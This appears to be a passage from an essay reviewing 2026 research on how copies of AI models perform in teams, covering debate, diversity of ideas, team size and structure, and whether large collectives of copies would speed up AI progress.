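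Even then, agents have to pass on what they know and use what they hear. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, each agent saw only part of the evidence. Debate was more accurate than a set of separate answers that used less compute, but less accurate than random guessing among the four options. It was also less accurate than a control in which the messages didn't match the problem.

Discussion can also talk agents out of correct answers. Let a be the probability that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and b the probability that a right agent becomes wrong. If these stay constant, another round lowers average accuracy whenever it is already above

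p* = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, p* is 0.75. Agents that are right half the time improve to 60% after one round, while agents that are right 90% of the time fall to 84%. Stronger models may therefore have less to gain from debate, unless they are also better at keeping correct answers. Assuming constant a and b is unrealistic, since an agent is more likely to change its mind if all its peers disagree.

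These tests all use questions with known answers, and a majority vote helps little in choosing a research topic. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) comes closer to research because it uses an open-ended problem, packing shapes made of small squares as tightly as possible. It gave the model Kimi K2.7 a total of up to 100 million tokens, split among 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 sessions.

With small budgets, one long session did best. With the full budget, three sessions beat one by 264 points on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and beat ten by 355. On the usual Elo scale, three sessions would win about 82% of contests against one and 89% against ten. This is because a session's progress starts to slow after about 38 million tokens, so starting a new session at that point works better than continuing. With ten sessions, each one ends well before then.

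This experiment tested one model on one problem, and the best number of attempts would presumably differ elsewhere. But it varied the number of attempts while holding total computation fixed, which the studies of team size and creativity do not do. It also suggests that running several copies can help even if they don't talk to each other, because each one starts fresh.

### Leaders, juniors and experts

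*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how a team's organization affects how varied its ideas are. Teams of agents, mostly copies of the model DeepSeek-V3, wrote research proposals on 20 topics. For each way of organizing a team, the researchers ran 50 separate discussions per topic, each producing one proposal.

They measured spread with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of different ideas in a set. Fifty identical proposals score 1, and 50 with nothing in common score 50. Two groups of 25 identical proposals score 2 if the groups are completely unlike each other. The formula is

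Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. When five experts compared pairs of sets, they agreed with the score 87% of the time about which was more diverse.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Spread of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Junior researchers, as equals | Widest (8.08) |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and junior researchers in a hierarchy | Fairly wide |
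| Naive | Agents without roles | Narrow |
| Leader-led | A senior expert directing juniors | Narrow |
| Interdisciplinary | Experts from different fields | Narrowest (4.65) |

The score compares proposals from different discussions, so the interdisciplinary teams could score low even if each proposal combined several fields in an unusual way, as long as every discussion arrived at much the same combination. These teams had the highest quality rating, at 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the horizontal teams. DeepSeek-V3 gave these ratings itself, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings.

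Chen and colleagues blame "structural coupling", meaning that interaction leads agents to follow the same line of thought. They think agents treat agreement as a sign of correctness and drop unusual ideas too early, particularly when an expert is in charge. Expertise alone doesn't seem to be the problem, since in teams whose members had equal rank, senior roles led to more varied proposals than junior ones.

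Authority can't be the whole explanation either, because the naive teams had no leader and their proposals were about as narrow as those of the leader-led teams. Perhaps giving agents any role helps, as long as nobody is in charge. In a similar test, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 agents descriptions of real people to imitate. Teams whose members all had different descriptions scored 0.480 on novelty, compared with 0.541 for teams without descriptions. The two studies measure different things, so roles could still make a team's ideas more varied while making each one a little more ordinary.

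Teams can also get variety by mixing models instead of assigning roles. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, teams that combined o3 with models from two other companies scored lower on creativity than teams of o3 alone, however they held the discussion. The other models may have been weaker at this task. A mixed team would have to beat a team made up only of its best model to show that the variety was worth having.

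Chen and colleagues also varied group size from three to seven and report that the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Most of this fall, which they call a sharp loss of efficiency, comes from dividing by a larger number of agents. Multiplying the scores by group size gives totals of about 3.1 for three agents and 3.3 for seven, so the spread rose slightly. If it had not changed, the score per agent would still have fallen to 0.44. There is also no particular reason to expect the spread to grow in proportion to group size, since a discussion produces one proposal however many agents take part.

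This is a reason to run more groups rather than larger ones on a fixed budget. A discussion among seven agents uses at least twice as many tokens as one among three, so the same money would buy at least two three-agent discussions, each producing a proposal.

The order in which agents worked and talked also made a difference. Discussions started with the most varied ideas when agents wrote alone before seeing each other's work. Splitting a team into subgroups kept its members criticizing each other for longer. But subgroups reduced the spread of ideas from o1-mini, a reasoning model, and ideas from GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement. These differences between models make it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the loss of variety comes mainly from how agents interact and not from the models.

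### Agents that interact for months

Agents can also converge slowly, outside any single discussion. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 regularly active agents on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. Over several weeks, each agent's posts became less varied, and different agents' posts became slightly more alike.

Some agents' output stayed more varied. In interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, the owners of these agents cared more about novelty, supplied broader material and changed it when their agent became repetitive. Intervening more often was not enough by itself to keep output varied. In communities with more of these agents, the other agents' posts were also more varied.

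People choose how to run their agents and which communities to join, so these results don't show that an owner's input caused the variety. Moltbook's agents also aren't doing research. An experiment or a failed proof might give a research agent the kind of new material that these owners supplied. James Evans co-wrote this study too.

### What one model tends to propose

Organizing copies of a model well has limited benefit if they start with a narrow range of ideas. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, estimated this range from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, and asked each model for a new idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven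 kinds of research gap and seven kinds of method.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by a need to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Methods that mainly combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across kinds of gap (1 = perfectly even) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

Given a handful of related papers, a model will usually propose combining them, whereas people more often propose to explain something, measure it or test where an existing method fails.

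The instruction to look for gaps across the papers may have encouraged this. The human ideas also had the advantage of having been carried out and published, while the models' ideas were unfiltered first attempts. And the human ideas came from thousands of different groups, so a single laboratory would probably look narrow beside them too. This makes the comparison unfair to the models as individuals, but it is the right comparison for anyone who plans to replace many laboratories with copies of one model.

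In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model spread its ideas slightly less evenly across kinds of gap. For example, evenness was 0.658 for the smaller Qwen3 model and 0.640 for the larger one. The differences are small, but they give no reason to expect that scale alone will make ideas more varied.

In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving models different papers to read could make their ideas more varied. They used ten models to generate 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. The models received either the topic alone or the topic and eight papers, chosen in one of five ways. To measure variety, the researchers used another model to place ideas with similar meanings close together, then calculated the average distance between ideas.

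Ideas based on the same eight papers were 5.6 to 17.9% less spread out than ideas based on no papers. The researchers also pooled ideas based on different sets of papers. With four of the five methods of choosing papers, the pooled ideas were 10.2 to 18.1% more spread out than ideas based on no papers, and with the fifth the spread was about the same. Average quality and novelty hardly changed. Identical copies can therefore produce more varied ideas if they read different papers.

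In four-fifths of the ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the idea, from its motivation to the plan for testing it. Yu and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, in which agents with different backgrounds gave word-for-word identical answers when each had eight papers to read, but chose different ideas when each had only two.

Wang and colleagues also compared models from 2025 with their 2026 successors. When given no papers, the newer models produced more varied ideas than the older ones. When given papers, they produced ideas about as varied as before, so on average supplying papers went from slightly increasing variety to slightly reducing it (from +0.015 to −0.015 on their measure). The changes differed across the four model families. For example, Qwen's ideas became more varied and more novel, while Nemotron's became less varied.

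So the narrowness of older models may not be permanent, but it isn't steadily disappearing. The newer models' ideas also scored lower on quality, by 0.34 points out of 10 without papers and 0.09 with them. A language model gave these scores, which correlated only weakly with human ratings in a check on 20 ideas (rank correlation 0.31).

### Records on EinsteinArena

The best evidence for exchange comes from mathematics. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where anyone's AI agents can work on open problems. Each problem has a forum, a program that scores solutions and a public leaderboard with the best solutions. The site opened in March 2026, and by May agents had set records on 11 of its 15 problems.

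One of these problems is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In ordinary space the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the answer is unknown, and for about 40 years the best known arrangement had 582 spheres. Recent work raised this to 592 and then 593, and agents on EinsteinArena then found an arrangement of 594.

According to the paper, several agents made small improvements to arrangements in which some spheres still overlapped. One agent then found a much better arrangement, reducing the penalty for overlap from about 0.156 to 0.0119. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from the solution on the leaderboard and replaced the scoring formula with one that was easier to optimize, which almost eliminated the overlap. It then noticed that the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exact solution.

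Exchange clearly contributed here, because KawaiiCorgi built on a solution that another agent had made public. It is less clear whether the number of agents mattered or whether exchange was necessary, because Bianchi and colleagues did not run the same agents without the forum and leaderboard, or compare the total computation with that of earlier systems. Different people built the agents, which were not all copies of one model working for one developer, and these people are not asked to identify themselves. Variety among the agents or help from their owners could therefore explain some of the success.

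Open collaboration also contributed less to the headline result than it seems. The paper reports an improvement from 593 spheres to 604, but the agents on the site reached 594. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend that solution to 604. Those agents still built on earlier work, but they did so in a directed project that didn't emerge from the forum.

The 11 records vary a good deal in importance. On one problem, the best score improved from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. On another, about prime numbers, it rose from 0.92129 to 0.99490. But according to the paper, people already knew much better solutions to this second problem than earlier AI systems had found, and the "previous best" it lists is an AI system's score. The abstract's claim that all 11 results are better than any previous human solution is therefore doubtful.

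EinsteinArena's organizers chose the problems in advance and supplied a program to score every attempt, so agents could check a borrowed solution immediately instead of relying on the group's agreement. This may be why exchange helped here but narrowed the range of ideas in the experiments with research proposals, where agents had to choose their own questions and had no such program for checking whether an unusual idea was good.

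## What do the human patterns imply for large collectives of AI copies?

The human findings offer little guidance on how many AI copies a developer should run, and somewhat more on how to divide them into teams. The best reason to doubt large collectives is that copies of one model are so alike, which Wu, Wang and Evans didn't examine in their 2019 study of team size.

A sceptic could argue as follows:

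1. Large groups mostly develop existing ideas.
2. Copies of one AI model form a very large and very uniform group.
3. Fast AI progress needs disruptive ideas.
4. So adding copies speeds up AI progress by less than their number suggests.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, by the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026). They argue that uniform groups settle too early on whatever looks promising, and that an AI model asked to criticise its own work will generally miss what it missed the first time. They draw on mathematical models of problem-solving and the history of science, not on citation data, and conclude that developers should combine different AI models.

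Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the link to team size in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, citing the 2019 study alongside evidence that large groups of language models converge. The claim that AI progress needs disruptive ideas and the conclusion about extra copies go beyond what these papers argue.

### Total number and team size

The 2019 study measured team size as the number of authors on each paper, not the total number of scientists, so its finding bears on how a developer organises AI copies rather than how many there are. A developer with 100,000 copies could put them all on one project, which would be a team of 100,000 by the study's definition, or give each copy its own project, which would make them 100,000 solo authors.

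Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. A single team of 30,000 would contain about 450 million pairs of agents that might need to exchange information. Splitting the same agents into 3,000 teams of ten would leave only 135,000 pairs within teams.

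These agents don't yet form a collective that runs its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

The human evidence is a poor guide even to how a single team of thousands of agents would perform, so any prediction is a guess. Few papers in the 2019 study had more than ten authors. The decline in disruption with team size was small, and it was absent in engineering and computer science. Huang and Xie dispute even the direction of the effect.

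Wang and Chen's group directly compared ways of organising copies. They divided 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, into 100 solo agents, ten teams of ten or one team of 100. The copies worked for 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips or turning a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Teammates worked as equals and shared a forum. A program scored every solution, and only the best one counted.

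Ten teams of ten beat 100 solo agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8 to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best solo agent.

The paper explains this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution, then

expected best score = μ + σ · a(N)

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score from one attempt, and a(N) is the expected largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A solo agent or a team can make an attempt. The table applies the model to the machine-learning task of classifying the nodes of a network.

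| 100 copies arranged as | μ | σ | Attempts (N) | a(N) | Predicted best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
| Teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.54 | 92.1 |

The predicted advantage for teams was 12.7%, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so its expected score is its average. For nine of the 12 tasks, the model correctly predicted which of the two arrangements in the table would win.

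Sharing results also helped. On the same task, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten solo agents averaged 69.1. Teammates quickly adopted each other's improvements. In one run, six of eight agents resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes.

Wang and colleagues think this copying helps small teams but makes large ones converge on a single solution. That is plausible, but they ran only one to five teams of each size above ten. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only new and unread posts, so members may have lost track of useful older ones. Since every task had a fixed goal and an automatic score, the experiment is better evidence about improving solutions than about finding new research questions.

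### Which human causes apply to copies?

Wu and colleagues suggested several causes for the decline in disruption but didn't test them. Whether copies would show the same decline depends on which of these causes are real. The table covers their suggestions and the causes behind the other human patterns.

| Cause in human groups | Does it apply to copies? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pressure | Indirectly | Copies don't need grants, but a developer pays for their computation and may prefer safe projects. |
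| Careers and credit | Mostly not | Copies have no careers to protect, though their training may reward quick and visible success. |
| Coordination | Yes, in another form | Copies don't travel or change jobs, but they spend tokens on messages and can wait for each other. |
| Limited individual knowledge | Much less | One copy knows something about most fields, but other copies have the same gaps. |
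| Hierarchy | Only if someone creates it | A developer can appoint a manager or let copies work as equals. |
| Preference for recent, popular work | Probably for popular work | Popular approaches are common in training data, but the newest work may be missing from it. |
| Limited attention | Partly | Copies read quickly, but each can hold only so much text, and people still have to judge the results. |
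| Shared background | Yes, more strongly | Copies have identical weights and differ only in context and task. |

If large human teams are cautious mainly because they depend on grants, dividing copies into small teams would not make them bolder. If they are cautious because groups settle on whatever every member can accept, large groups of copies could be cautious too. In Wang and Chen's experiment, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

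The absence of careers also has a drawback. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that science gives extra credit to people who succeed with an unpopular approach, which keeps some researchers working on unlikely ideas. Suppose 1,000 people can choose between an approach with a 60% chance of success and one with a 40% chance, and everyone who backs a successful approach shares the credit equally. If 600 choose the first and 400 the second, everyone expects the same credit, so nobody gains by switching. Copies told to choose the approach most likely to work would all choose the first.

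A single developer can solve that problem more easily than a scientific community can, by assigning 400 copies to the less likely approach. Noticing that this approach exists is harder, since all the copies may overlook it.

Broad knowledge may be the copies' greatest advantage. In Jones's account, human teams grow because each person can master only a small part of a field. A copy that already knows some chemistry and some statistics needs fewer colleagues and avoids much of the work of learning a second field. Small teams of copies might therefore manage projects that now take large human teams. But copies start with the same knowledge, so adding another brings in less new knowledge than adding a human specialist would, unless the new copy has read or discovered something different.

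Singer and Garzino Demo seem too optimistic in expecting the burden of coordinating AI agents to be manageable and often negligible. The Qwen teams with a manager that assigned work and collected reports did worse than both flat teams and solo agents on all three tasks tested. On a hydrogeology task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the flat teams' average of 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. A better design might avoid these problems, but they arose even without the personal friction that affects human teams.

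Human attention will probably be harder to expand than the number of copies. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that submissions to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR grew 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, without comparable growth in reviewers. At Anthropic, a system that looks for worrying agent behaviour flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a person. The system screens for safety, not scientific merit, but it gives an idea of how little agent activity people can read.

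A small pilot study found a similar problem inside research teams. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), participants generated material faster than they could evaluate it together, and private sessions with AI made it harder for them to keep a shared understanding. One participant called AI "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". The paper offers these observations as hypotheses and doesn't estimate the size of the effects.

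### How much does uniformity cost?

A simple model shows how similarity could reduce the value of extra copies. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose each copy proposes one idea for the same problem, and the values of the ideas follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Part of each idea's value comes from something all the copies share, such as a useful habit of thought or a blind spot. The rest is particular to the copy. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of ρ, the value of one idea is

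value = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Z

S is the same for every copy and Z is different for each, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Running more copies gives more chances of a high Z but doesn't change S, which averages zero across problems. So

expected best value = √(1 − ρ) · a(N)

For 1,000 independent searchers, the expected best result is 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. A correlation of 0.75 between searchers' results multiplies this by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, giving 1.62, and about 12 independent searchers would do as well. With a correlation of 0.25, the expected best result is 2.81, and about 240 independent searchers would do as well.

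| Number of copies | ρ = 0 (independent) | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.81 | 1.62 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 3.80 | 2.19 |

At a correlation of 0.75, going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 raises the expected best result by 0.57 standard deviations. Keeping 1,000 copies but lowering the correlation to 0.25 raises it by 1.19, about twice as much. However, the same hundredfold increase adds only 1.14 even when the searchers are independent, so a large group of very different people would also face diminishing returns to searching.

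The copies would also tend to fail together. With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 1,000 ideas would be worse than an average idea on about 3% of problems, which would almost never happen with independent searchers.

The conclusion depends heavily on the correlation between the values of ideas, which the experiments with agents don't measure. They measure how similar ideas are in meaning, but two similar ideas can have quite different values if one contains a fatal mistake. Human researchers also share textbooks, methods and fashions, so their correlation isn't zero either. If it were 0.25 for people and 0.75 for copies, and the average idea were equally good in both groups, it would take tens of millions of copies to match 1,000 people in this model. If the copies' average idea were 1.19 standard deviations better, 1,000 copies would be enough.

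The model also assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideas' true values, the judge's favourite from 1,000 independent ideas has an expected value of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. A perfect judge would get the same result from 1,000 copies whose ideas have a correlation of 0.75 with one another. A developer who judges ideas poorly might therefore gain more from improving that judgement than from making the copies more varied.

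There is some evidence that repeated runs of a strong model add little. In Wang and Chen's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored high but gained little from repeated runs because it varied little from one to the next. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the researchers could run eight teams of ten Qwen agents, which scored 52.0 on the proof task against 47.9 for GPT-5.6-sol. The Qwen teams scored higher on four of the eight tasks compared at equal price.

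Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. A developer can increase the randomness in their outputs, give them different roles or perspectives, or use models with different training data or architectures. In the model above, randomness changes Z but probably doesn't change S. A different perspective may change S somewhat. So may different reading, which made ideas more varied in the experiments with retrieved papers. A separately trained model is the most likely to have a different S, but its ideas may also be worse on average, as may have happened in the mixed teams Hu and colleagues tested.

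### Societies of agents and teams with people

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect progress to come from large, organised societies of agents and people rather than from a single enormous mind, so Evans himself doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion from the 2019 study. In their account, an agent facing a hard problem could split into copies, give each a different part of the problem, let them disagree and combine what they found. Copies made for a subproblem could split again.

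They compare this to earlier advances such as language, writing and bureaucracy, which let people accomplish together what none could do or even understand alone. They add that almost none of the research on team size, composition and hierarchy has yet been applied to AI reasoning.

Their main evidence comes from inside single models. In earlier work by Evans and others, models trained only to reason accurately began to produce something like a debate between different points of view, with questions and corrections. The researchers then deliberately encouraged this behaviour and concluded that it is one cause of the models' advantage on hard problems.

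This appears to conflict with Singer and Garzino Demo's view that a model's internal critics share its blind spots. Both could be right. Reviewing reasoning from another perspective can catch a mistake even when the same model does the review, but is unlikely to supply a fact or concept the model never learned. An organised society of copies would then be good at finding errors but less good at finding facts or concepts that every copy lacks.

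A related weakness of the comparison with human history is that writing and bureaucracy connected people who had led different lives, while newly split copies start out identical. The copies could become more different by running different experiments and remembering the results. Evans and his coauthors make a forecast without testing it, and they don't compare an organised society of copies with the same copies working separately.

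People could be another source of variety. Emami and colleagues argue that researchers should study scientists and agents together, as a single system, instead of concentrating on how much agents can do alone. They write the value of such a team as

U = CA − CD

CA is how much better the team does than its best member could alone, and CD is the overhead of working together, including messages and mental effort. Adding a person to a group of copies is worthwhile only if CA exceeds CD.

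Emami and colleagues describe a theoretical computer scientist who used Gemini 3 Pro to write up a minor result. The model drafted the paper and expanded the proofs, while the scientist pointed out missing earlier work and corrected a mistaken assumption. Another copy of the model might not provide this kind of outside check. But Emami and colleagues chose published success stories, and they acknowledge that people and AI together seldom outperform the better of the two.

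They also tested whether an agent knows when to ask for help. Given the option, a GPT-5-mini agent asked one question across ten research tasks. When told to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24, compared with 0.39 for an agent that couldn't ask. The questions got only an automatic message to continue, so the test doesn't show whether asking would help if the answers were useful.

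Emami and colleagues expect human help to be most valuable on open-ended research, where an expert's judgement matters, and least valuable where a program can check the answer. That seems sensible, but one person directing thousands of copies adds only one more perspective to the group. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which people still set the research direction and 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations. The research directions for all that work might then come from only 100 people.

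### Does fast AI progress need disruptive ideas?

The claim that AI progress needs disruptive ideas is the least certain of the three premises. Much of AI progress may be developmental work, which large groups do well.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes progress as building a large computer, training a model to predict text and then using other techniques to draw out its abilities. OpenAI has long tracked the training step with one measure, log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. A large collective can pursue a goal like repeatedly improving one number, because everyone can tell whether a change helped.

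The same figures can also support the sceptic. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to what came after the first stage of training, including the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A new approach may therefore have mattered more than steady improvement in prediction.

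But an important new approach can score low on the disruption index. Reasoning models are language models with further training, so later papers could easily cite the paper that introduced them together with the work it built on, and it would then score as developmental. The sceptic uses "disruptive" in two senses. The human data measure disruption as the index defines it, while AI progress may need new ideas of any kind, including ones that extend earlier work.

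Older examples suggest that both new designs and refinements can produce large gains. According to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, surpassed an earlier translation system three years later with 61 times less training computation. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero, matched its predecessor at Go one year later with eight times less. The Transformer's gain averaged about a factor of four per year, so it was larger in total but slower. The two systems were built for different tasks, and the comparison doesn't show which kind of work is generally more productive.

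New ideas and their later development also depend on each other. *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research* (2026) gives the example of REST, a way of organising software that communicates over the web. Roy Fielding developed it mostly with his adviser, Dick Taylor, and larger teams later refined, standardised and extended it. One example can't show how common this pattern is, but it suggests that a large collective could be useful for developing existing ideas even if it rarely produces original ones.

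Copies may be particularly useful for checking and extending existing results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the test's ceiling 15 months later. A developer can divide this useful work among many copies, although rerunning a study's code can't show whether the study asked a good question.

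The reply to the sceptic supports large numbers of copies more than it supports large teams, and none of this is a reason to put all the copies in one team. In Wang and Chen's experiment, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100, even though the tasks rewarded improving a solution, which is close to developmental work.

### Do extra copies yield less than their number suggests?

The sceptic's conclusion is probably true, but for reasons that have little to do with disruption. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to run, even unlimited help with the other half can at most double its speed. Copies may also repeat each other's work or compete for the same computers.

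Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. This is a guess, and Anthropic's own estimate implied that they would need to work closer to 40 times as fast. Adding copies would probably help less than the same increase in speed, because some steps have to be done in order.

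Anthropic is the best real case so far. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a report on the company on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

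Staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure and the doubling of progress cover different periods, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for the sceptic's conclusion than it seems. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model, while the rate of progress is an average since October 2025. Productivity in individual tasks is also not the same thing as the number of copies at work.

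METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so a lack of disruptive ideas had not yet visibly slowed Anthropic down. But this doesn't test copies working alone, because people remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The people at Anthropic may therefore still be supplying the ideas that the sceptic thinks a collective of copies would lack.
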